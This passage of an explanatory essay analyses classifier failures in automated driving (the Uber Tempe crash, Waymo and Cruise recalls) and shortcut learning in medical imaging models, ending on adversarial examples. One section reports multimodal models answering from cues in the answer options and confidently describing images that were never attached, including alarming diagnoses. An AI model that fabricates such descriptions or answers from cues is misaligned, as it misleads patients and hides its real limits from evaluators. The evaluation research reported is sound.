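The right straight line is easier to pick out in hindsight. People often walk towards a lane and then stop to let a car pass, so a car that brakes whenever such a line crosses its path will often brake unnecessarily. The system may also have had a reason to discard the history, since a sudden change of class can mean that the software has confused two objects. But the woman's class changed at least six times in under five seconds, and the system discarded her history each time.

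The label "bicycle" was arguably correct, since she would count as a bicyclist in *SemanticKITTI*. The prediction of her path was wrong because it rested on the assumption that bicycles travel along lanes. Making the classifier match its taxonomy more closely would not have fixed the error.

### What the missing crosswalk explains

According to the NTSB, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. This seems to conflict with another passage in the report, where the NTSB explains that the system could predict a mid-block crossing for anyone it continuously classified as a pedestrian. If the system could recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks, it could never have made such a prediction.

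The missing crosswalk explains why the system had no crossing goal ready for her, but not why it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. The map might also have influenced the classifier, but the NTSB describes no such connection. Its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* contains almost the same two statements and does not resolve the conflict. The sentence about the crosswalk most likely merges two separate failures, one of classification and one of prediction.

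Changing Uber's system to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block would work only if the system recognised them as pedestrians. It would not have helped a woman whom the system classified at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Keeping her tracking history would have helped however the system classified her.

We also cannot tell from one crash whether the classifier had a systematic problem with people pushing bicycles. The class may have changed because the classifier's concept of a pedestrian differs from the human one, since a person and a bicycle together have an unusual shape, or because the data from a distant object at night were noisy. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test the classifier on many people with and without bicycles, in the same light and at the same distances.

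### Why the car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system had assigned the woman to a class that had a goal, and it predicted that her path would put her in the car's lane. The class was still wrong, but this no longer mattered much because the system had correctly predicted an imminent collision. The car's response now depended on its rules for emergencies.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

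If the danger remained after the second was up, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed more than a second to reach 7 m/s². A car that started braking at 1.2 seconds under both limits would still have hit the woman at more than 30 miles per hour, by a rough calculation. Police tests indicated that without these limits the Volvo could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have brought it almost to a stop before it reached her.

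The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was active. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded. It varied the woman's walking speed and direction to create 20 versions of the crash and assumed the driver did nothing. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided the woman in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

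These results come from the car's manufacturer, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walk in a straight line. The speed was also at the edge of the system's range for pedestrians, which went up to 43 miles per hour. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research tested the same model on a closed course, with a motorised dummy that pushed a bicycle across the road at night-time crash speed. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

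### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. That finding does not mention classification. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five.

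The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the car at 5 miles per hour could see a colleague in similar clothes from about 194 metres away. In ordinary driving the distance would probably be shorter, because the officer was moving slowly and knew that someone would be there. But 194 metres is far more than the car needed to stop.

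Uber had made this inattention more likely. It used to put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events, but gave both jobs to a single operator in autumn 2017. The cars had cameras facing the operators, yet supervisors rarely looked at the videos. In the videos they did check between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Research on automation has found that people are poor at monitoring a system that seldom fails, and the operator in the crash had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

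Uber should also have expected misclassification. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators routinely saw people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. Yet Uber had no safety division and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also lists the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

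Dividing the blame for the crash into percentages makes little sense, because any one of four things would probably have saved the woman's life: a stable and correct class, a tracking history that survived changes of class, Volvo's emergency braking, or an operator who was watching the road. The crash would not have happened as it did without the classifier's errors, but they were fatal only because nothing else compensated for them.

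### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a different system. The new software kept an object's previous positions when the object's class changed, which made wrong classes less harmful. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, which improved predictions for people it classified correctly.

Uber also removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed hard braking to lessen an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change from 5 to 20 m/s³. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in the car and used a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company created a separate safety department.

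To estimate how its software changes would have affected the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 version. It reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. The software started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which Uber reported would have prevented the crash. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid it. But the new version differed from the old one in several ways, so the replay does not show how much each change contributed. Uber also knew about this crash when it revised the software, so the result is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

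Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. The Tempe car had been allowed to drive at 45. Unnecessary hard braking is more dangerous at higher speeds, and longer routes have more kinds of objects that a car could misclassify.

### What later recalls blame

US law requires companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Companies write these filings themselves. The filings are much shorter than an NTSB report, but they are useful for comparing what companies believe went wrong. Some describe a failure to recognise something, and others describe a wrong prediction or a poor rule for what to do next.

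In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw the pedestrian in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the car could not stop in time. Autoblog (2023) reported that the car then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet, or about 6 metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise's software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on who or what was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the collision seemed. An attachment to the filing explains that the car could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise therefore blames the choice of response, which relies on categories of collision, such as frontal or side. A car could correctly recognise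 a pedestrian before an impact and still respond badly because it misjudged the impact.

Waymo's 2024 recall followed a collision with an object that is easy to name, a wooden utility pole. A driverless Waymo car hit the pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The recall covered 672 vehicles, the company's entire fleet, according to WTOP's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self driving vehicles for software map updates* (2024). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, Waymo lists three conditions for such a collision. The pole must be within the boundaries of the road with no hard edge marked around it on the map, it must be in the car's intended path, and the perception system must give it a low "damage score".

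The damage score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. If so, Waymo is close to blaming a category, because the car treated a solid pole as relatively harmless to hit. But the software may have labeled the pole correctly and still attached the wrong consequences to the label, just as Uber's system attached the wrong goal to "bicycle". Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on the recall, asks how a low score for utility poles could have passed Waymo's reviews, simulations and road tests. To fix the problem, Waymo changed both the map and how the software responds to poles.

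### The cars that passed school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car passed close to students who were getting off, then drove down the other side of the bus past the stop arm.

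Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to how its cars applied a rule against blocking priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses, and not to a failure to recognise school buses. The rule caused no known problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

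According to the published account, the fault therefore came from a prediction combined with a driving rule. Recognising the bus contributed to the fault, because the rule applied to the bus as a priority vehicle. Waymo's remedy was to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The company updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It reported no collisions but knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

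A later incident had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

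Here the wrong category came from a person. The software had stopped the car and sent the assistant the right question, but the car's next action depended on a single answer. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency may still find other contributing factors, such as what the assistant could see.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, into school bus safety violations by 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports the agency's finding that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

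The query was still open in late November 2026, and it does not establish that the remedy failed. Later incidents could come from the original fault, from mistakes by remote assistants, or from something else. The cause matters because changing the priority between two driving rules cannot correct a remote assistant's wrong answer, which would need a different remedy, such as better training.

Other filings are similarly mixed. Cruise reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* that its software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, whose front and rear sections can turn separately. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. These are failures of prediction and response, respectively. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall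 Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how much a wrong category contributed.

These recalls are too few, and their descriptions too brief, to show which kind of failure is most common. Companies can also describe the same fault differently, so "the software did not stop for the flood" and "the software did not classify the flood as impassable" might refer to the same line of code.

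### A death on Interstate 80

News reports of a collision usually contain even less information about its cause. At about 2:30 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The driver told the police that Full Self-Driving was on, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Told CHP Full Self-Driving Was Active in Fatal I-80 Crash* (2026). Despite its name, this feature requires a human driver to supervise the car.

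The most detailed account is *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on American news reports. According to the police's initial review of the dashcam video, the car was travelling at about 70 miles per hour when the man walked from the right shoulder across the road into its path. The car braked and steered left, but its right front corner hit him. At least one other vehicle then struck him as he lay on the road.

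The video is compatible with several explanations, so it doesn't show whether the car failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car may have recognised him as soon as he came into view of its cameras, but had too little room to stop. From 70 miles per hour, a car braking hard, at 9 m/s², takes about 3.5 seconds and 55 metres to stop. The car in the video may instead have recognised him early but predicted that he would stay on the shoulder. It may also have classified him wrongly at first, as Uber's car did, and reacted only when he was directly ahead.

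The braking also does not prove that the software recognised him as a person. A car can brake for an obstacle without classifying it as a person, and the driver himself may have braked or steered. The driver said that Full Self-Driving was on, but by early November the police had not published any check of the car's data.

Deciding among these explanations would take a record like the one the NTSB had for Tempe. It would need to show when the system first detected the man, what class and path it assigned to him at each moment, and whether the software or the driver operated the brakes. Without the Tempe record, investigators would have known that an automated car hit a woman in the dark without braking, but not that it had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier.

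## Diagnoses based on the wrong features

A flaw in a diagnostic classifier can stay hidden for longer than the misclassifications in Tempe, which were discovered because the car hit someone. The program may give the right answer for a reason unrelated to the disease. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with portable scanners, a program can find most of the pneumonia cases there just by recognising the scanner.

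The scanner is then a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the position. It used the position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the shapes changed corners. An ordinary test could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the right answers on it.

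### Why training favours the easy feature

Suppose that portable scanners leave a small metal marker in the image, and that most pneumonia patients in the training data have it. In a simplified network that computes a weighted sum of features and turns it into a probability p, each image changes the weight of a feature x in proportion to (y − p) × x, where y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. Training then goes roughly like this:

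1. At first, p is about 0.5 for every image, so every image changes the weights.
2. The marker looks the same each time, so nearly all the marked images of sick patients push its weight in the same direction. Pneumonia can be faint or dense and can appear in either lung, so its images push on many different weights. The marker's weight grows fastest.
3. Soon p is close to 1 for sick patients with the marker. For them y − p is now almost zero, so their images hardly change the weights any more, although they show what pneumonia looks like.
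4. Only the exceptions still have much influence, such as sick patients without the marker. If there are few of them, the network may learn little about the disease.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly explain that, with the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that gradient descent already favours simple functions. In a related effect, animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fail to learn a second signal that predicts it equally well.

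A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. The network that sorted stars and moons had a separate weight for each position in the picture. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it could not have taken the same shortcut, but it can easily detect a metal marker.

### What a scanner marker is worth

In a hypothetical hospital, 400 of 1,000 X-rayed patients have pneumonia. The marker appears in the images of 360 patients with pneumonia and 60 patients without it. A classifier that reports pneumonia when it finds the marker, and only then, is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. The table compares this hospital with two others where only 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia.

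| | Home hospital | Pneumonia rare, marker still linked to it | Pneumonia rare, marker on half of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Cases found | 360 | 9 | 5 |
| False alarms | 60 | 99 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Share of reports that are correct | 86% | 8% | 1% |

At the second hospital, most reports are false alarms only because the disease is rare. A test based on real signs of pneumonia would do no better if it also found 90 percent of the sick and wrongly reported 10 percent of the healthy. At the third hospital, staff use portable scanners for half of all patients whatever their illness, so the shortcut itself fails and the classifier is no better than a coin toss. At a hospital whose scanners leave no marker, the classifier would report nobody, so it would miss all ten cases but still be 99 percent accurate.

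### Recognising the hospital

A similar problem occurred with real X-rays in an early and influential study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels there also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

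A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on a combined set of new images from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank most sick patients in that set above most healthy ones.

A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two sources. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but it did not need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

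This shows that the pneumonia network could have used the shortcut, but not that it did. To find out, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two | AUC in Indiana |
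|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The exact figures for Indiana are uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

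The shortcut may have inflated the test score more than it damaged the network. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, no worse than the 0.756 and 0.725 of networks trained on only one of those sources. The danger is that a hospital in Indiana would expect the test score of 0.931.

Training and using a network at a single hospital does not solve the problem either. Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 versus 32.8 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

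### Ink on skin and letters on X-rays

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) used magnified photographs of skin to test how such markings affect a melanoma classifier. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the scores for melanoma and led to significantly more false alarms on harmless moles. Such false alarms could lead to unnecessary operations. A likely reason for the higher scores is that doctors mark suspicious lesions more often, a risk that *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* also raises.

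A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers needed training images quickly and many took X-rays of COVID patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach by combining 408 COVID images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 older NIH images. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Spanish region of Valencia.

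DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler networks did not generalise better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some COVID patients might have had normal-looking lungs, but the loss remained when only patients with visible signs counted as positive. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which came from COVID and non-COVID patients in the same region, also did badly on images from elsewhere.

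DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to find out what the networks relied on. X-rays usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the collections. Swapping the letters in one pair of images raised the predicted odds of COVID about a millionfold for the healthy patient and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the COVID patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease, since maps of the regions that influenced their predictions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to real signs of COVID.

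### The patients who had already been treated

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain.

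The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and 80 percent of the pneumothorax images had one. The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and its overall score mainly reflected its performance on patients who had already been treated.

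Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for cases where a class contains unlabelled subgroups and a model does much worse on some of them than its average suggests. A shortcut is only one possible cause. A network for hip fractures found 98.1 percent of all fractures but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones, which are rare and hard to see. In a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints, which the original labels had often missed. Poor performance on worn joints matters less, since they are rarely urgent or surprising.

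### Removing and swapping the image

The studies so far concern classifiers that receive only an image. Large multimodal models also receive text, such as a question or a medical history, and the text can contain its own shortcuts. A simple way to look for them is to remove the image and count how many answers the model still gets right.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the pictures from multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. The accuracy of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on questions from *JAMA*. These scores alone do not prove that GPT-5 used shortcuts, because most questions also describe the patient, and a good doctor could guess some diagnoses from the description. The researchers therefore chose 175 questions that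 clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. GPT-5 still got 37.7 percent right without it, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Its score fell to 20 percent when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had probably picked up clues from the original options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4 percent because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

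Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models of 2025 kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average when the images were removed from six benchmarks. This figure includes lucky guesses, so it is less striking than it sounds. One of the benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 80 percent with images would keep 62.5 percent of its accuracy by guessing at random. Their other result is harder to attribute to guessing. They trained a small language model on the text of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

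The same study suggests that filtering out such questions is difficult. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent on the remaining microscopy questions. But guessing among five options should give about 20 percent, so the filter probably makes models look worse than they are. It also discards questions that a model would have got right by looking at the image.

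Removing the image also creates an unnatural situation, in which some models refuse to answer, some guess, and some describe an image that does not exist. Replacing it with another patient's image is a better test, because the model receives a normal input for which the right answer is known. Gu and colleagues tried this on 40 questions, choosing new images that made one of the originally wrong answers correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The model evidently used the new image in many cases, and some of the drop may have come from images that were harder to interpret.

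Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison, in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the original X-ray twice, first with one that had the same correct answer and then with one that had the opposite answer. A system that uses the images should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

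One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its correct answers about equally often whether the right answer stayed the same or was reversed (14 and 15 percent), so its answers depended on the image but not on the disease. Three other multimodal models and a classifier that received only the image did better. They kept 74 to 82 percent of their correct answers when the right answer stayed the same and changed 48 to 60 percent of those answers when it was reversed.

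These four systems may have been poor at reading X-rays, rather than ignoring the image about half the time. They were right about 60 to 69 percent of the swapped X-rays, roughly the same as for the originals. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 percent.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 6 to 34 percent of the four systems' correct answers, compared with 3 to 15 percent when the researchers covered an equally large area elsewhere. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region, so a doctor could not use the systems' confidence to tell which answers were based on the visible disease.

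Whether a model uses the image can also depend on the question. One test in *ModaLens* (2026) used 427 questions whose correct answers changed when the image was swapped. After the swap, accuracy fell by 65 percentage points on questions about disease but did not fall on questions about which part of the body was visible. A model that passes a swap test on easy questions can therefore still fail it on questions about disease.

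### What is known about products in use

Most of this evidence comes from research models and public benchmarks, but Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe. Their study shows that a product can reach the market even though ink affects its results. It covered only one product in 2019, so it provides little evidence of how common such flaws are today.

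The COVID classifiers probably harmed few patients. In a 2021 article by his computer science department, the Allen School, DeGrave says that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. At least one model had been installed in several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable COVID imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

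Patients can use general-purpose chatbots without any such filter. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about medical and other images without attaching any, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time. When asked repeatedly for diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than normal results. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

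### How shortcuts are caught

The most common check is *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from hospitals that did not supply its training data. It exposed the problems with pneumonia and COVID classifiers. But it can only detect shortcuts that stop working at the new hospitals. Chest drains are associated with collapsed lungs in every hospital that treats them, so a network that looks for drains may pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If these are also linked to COVID there, some of the networks' remaining performance comes from shortcuts.

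A model that doesn't rely on shortcuts can still perform worse at a new hospital, because the cases there may be harder or labelled by different criteria. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested other explanations before attributing the drop to the letters on the X-rays and the patients' positions.

Subgroup checks can find a shortcut that works everywhere, but only if someone has labelled the subgroup. Hospitals record age and sex but often not whether a drain is visible, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information developers have. Labelling every subgroup in advance takes a lot of expert time and covers only the groups someone thought of. Looking through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, can reveal unexpected groups but may miss rare ones.

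A computer can help by grouping images that the network represents similarly. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test on pneumothorax, 17 percent of the images in a group with many errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in a group with few errors. The same method failed to separate the important subgroups of limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the groups may also miss differences that can cause errors, such as slight changes in how a machine records the image, because training encourages networks to discard differences that seem irrelevant to the label.

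A third method is to create *counterfactual images*, which differ from real ones in a chosen feature, such as the letter on an X-ray. If the diagnosis changes, that is direct evidence that the feature influenced it, but a tester has to think of the feature first. DeGrave and colleagues partly avoided this requirement by training another network to make healthy patients' X-rays look like those of COVID patients and vice versa. That network altered the lungs, but also the letters and the edges of the image. When an edit changes several features at once, the tester can't tell which one mattered, and an unrealistic edit can change the diagnosis for reasons that would never arise in practice.

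Developers can also test data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that detect differences in sharpness or contrast. These networks could tell COVID patients from others in COVIDx, a popular collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such detectors provide a useful warning, but each finds only the kind of shortcut it was built for.

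### When context is evidence

Doctors also use more than the image to make a diagnosis. They know the patient's age and symptoms, and they expect more pneumonia on a ward for the very ill than in an outpatient clinic. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that an X-ray without clinical signs is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. So it would be unreasonable to reject a classifier merely because it uses information from outside the lungs.

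Bayes' rule shows how much the meaning of an X-ray can depend on how common a disease is at a hospital. Suppose a shadow is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2 percent, the odds of pneumonia before seeing the shadow are about 0.52 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives 5.2 to 1, or a probability of 84 percent. At Indiana, where the rate is 1 percent, the probability after seeing the same shadow is only 9 percent. A doctor at Indiana who assumed Mount Sinai's rate would treat many healthy people.

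Using the hospital as evidence is therefore legitimate in principle, but the classifier has to use the rate at the hospital where it is working. A network that has learned to associate Mount Sinai's scanners with its pneumonia rate will apply that rate to any hospital with similar scanners. Doctors also need to know what the score includes. If they think it reflects only the lungs, they may raise the probability again because the patient is on a ward with many pneumonia cases, counting the same fact twice. DeGrave made a similar point in the Allen School's article, saying that inferring COVID from old age is "not wrong per se" but that a doctor would not expect it from a program that is supposed to look for signs of disease.

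Some context is useless for making a diagnosis, even if it is accurate and the doctor knows about it, because it results from the diagnosis. A patient's age does not depend on whether anyone suspects a collapsed lung, but a chest drain is there because a doctor has already found one. A program that detects the drain only repeats that doctor's conclusion. It might help count treated patients in an archive, but not find undiagnosed ones.

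Surgical ink is a less clear case because it often reflects a doctor's suspicion, which is evidence that a mole is dangerous. A program that searches old records could reasonably use it. But the doctor who drew the mark wants an independent opinion, and if the ink raised the score, the result would wrongly seem to confirm the suspicion.

Whether a feature is legitimate depends partly on when the program will be used. A developer can ask whether the feature would be present at that moment if nobody had yet suspected the disease. For a pneumothorax detector in an emergency department, age passes this test but a chest drain does not, because most patients who arrive with a collapsed lung have no drain yet. A network that relies on drains would treat the missing drain as evidence that these patients are well.

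## Whether features invisible to people are errors or knowledge

A radiologist can see a chest drain and decide whether a program should rely on it. Networks also rely on patterns that people cannot see, and it is harder to tell whether these are mistakes or discoveries. Much of the evidence for these patterns comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a model but not people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a well-known case in which a network recognised a panda in a photograph, but reported a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after an imperceptible alteration.

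### How a tiny change crosses a boundary

A picture consists of so many numbers that small changes to all of them can add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 268,203 numbers in a 299 by 299 colour picture by either 0.001 or −0.001, and labels the picture a gibbon if the sum exceeds a threshold. Nobody would notice if every number changed by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the changes go up or down at random, most cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.5. If every change raises the sum, it moves by 268. Ordinary camera noise therefore has almost no effect, while an alteration designed for this classifier can push the sum past the threshold. Real networks are more complicated, but they can behave much like a weighted sum for unusual inputs, and small differences can grow from layer to layer.

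Some alterations to physical objects also cause misclassification. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, describes stickers that made a classifier label a stop sign as a yield sign, and patterned glasses that made face recognition software identify a female researcher as a male colleague 88 percent of the time. People can see the stickers and the glasses but consider them irrelevant to what the sign means or who the person is.

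An alteration made to fool one network often fools others, even ones with different designs and training data, and they often give the same wrong answer. This is hard to explain if the weakness comes from random noise that one network memorised, because another network should have memorised different noise.

### Training on labels that look wrong

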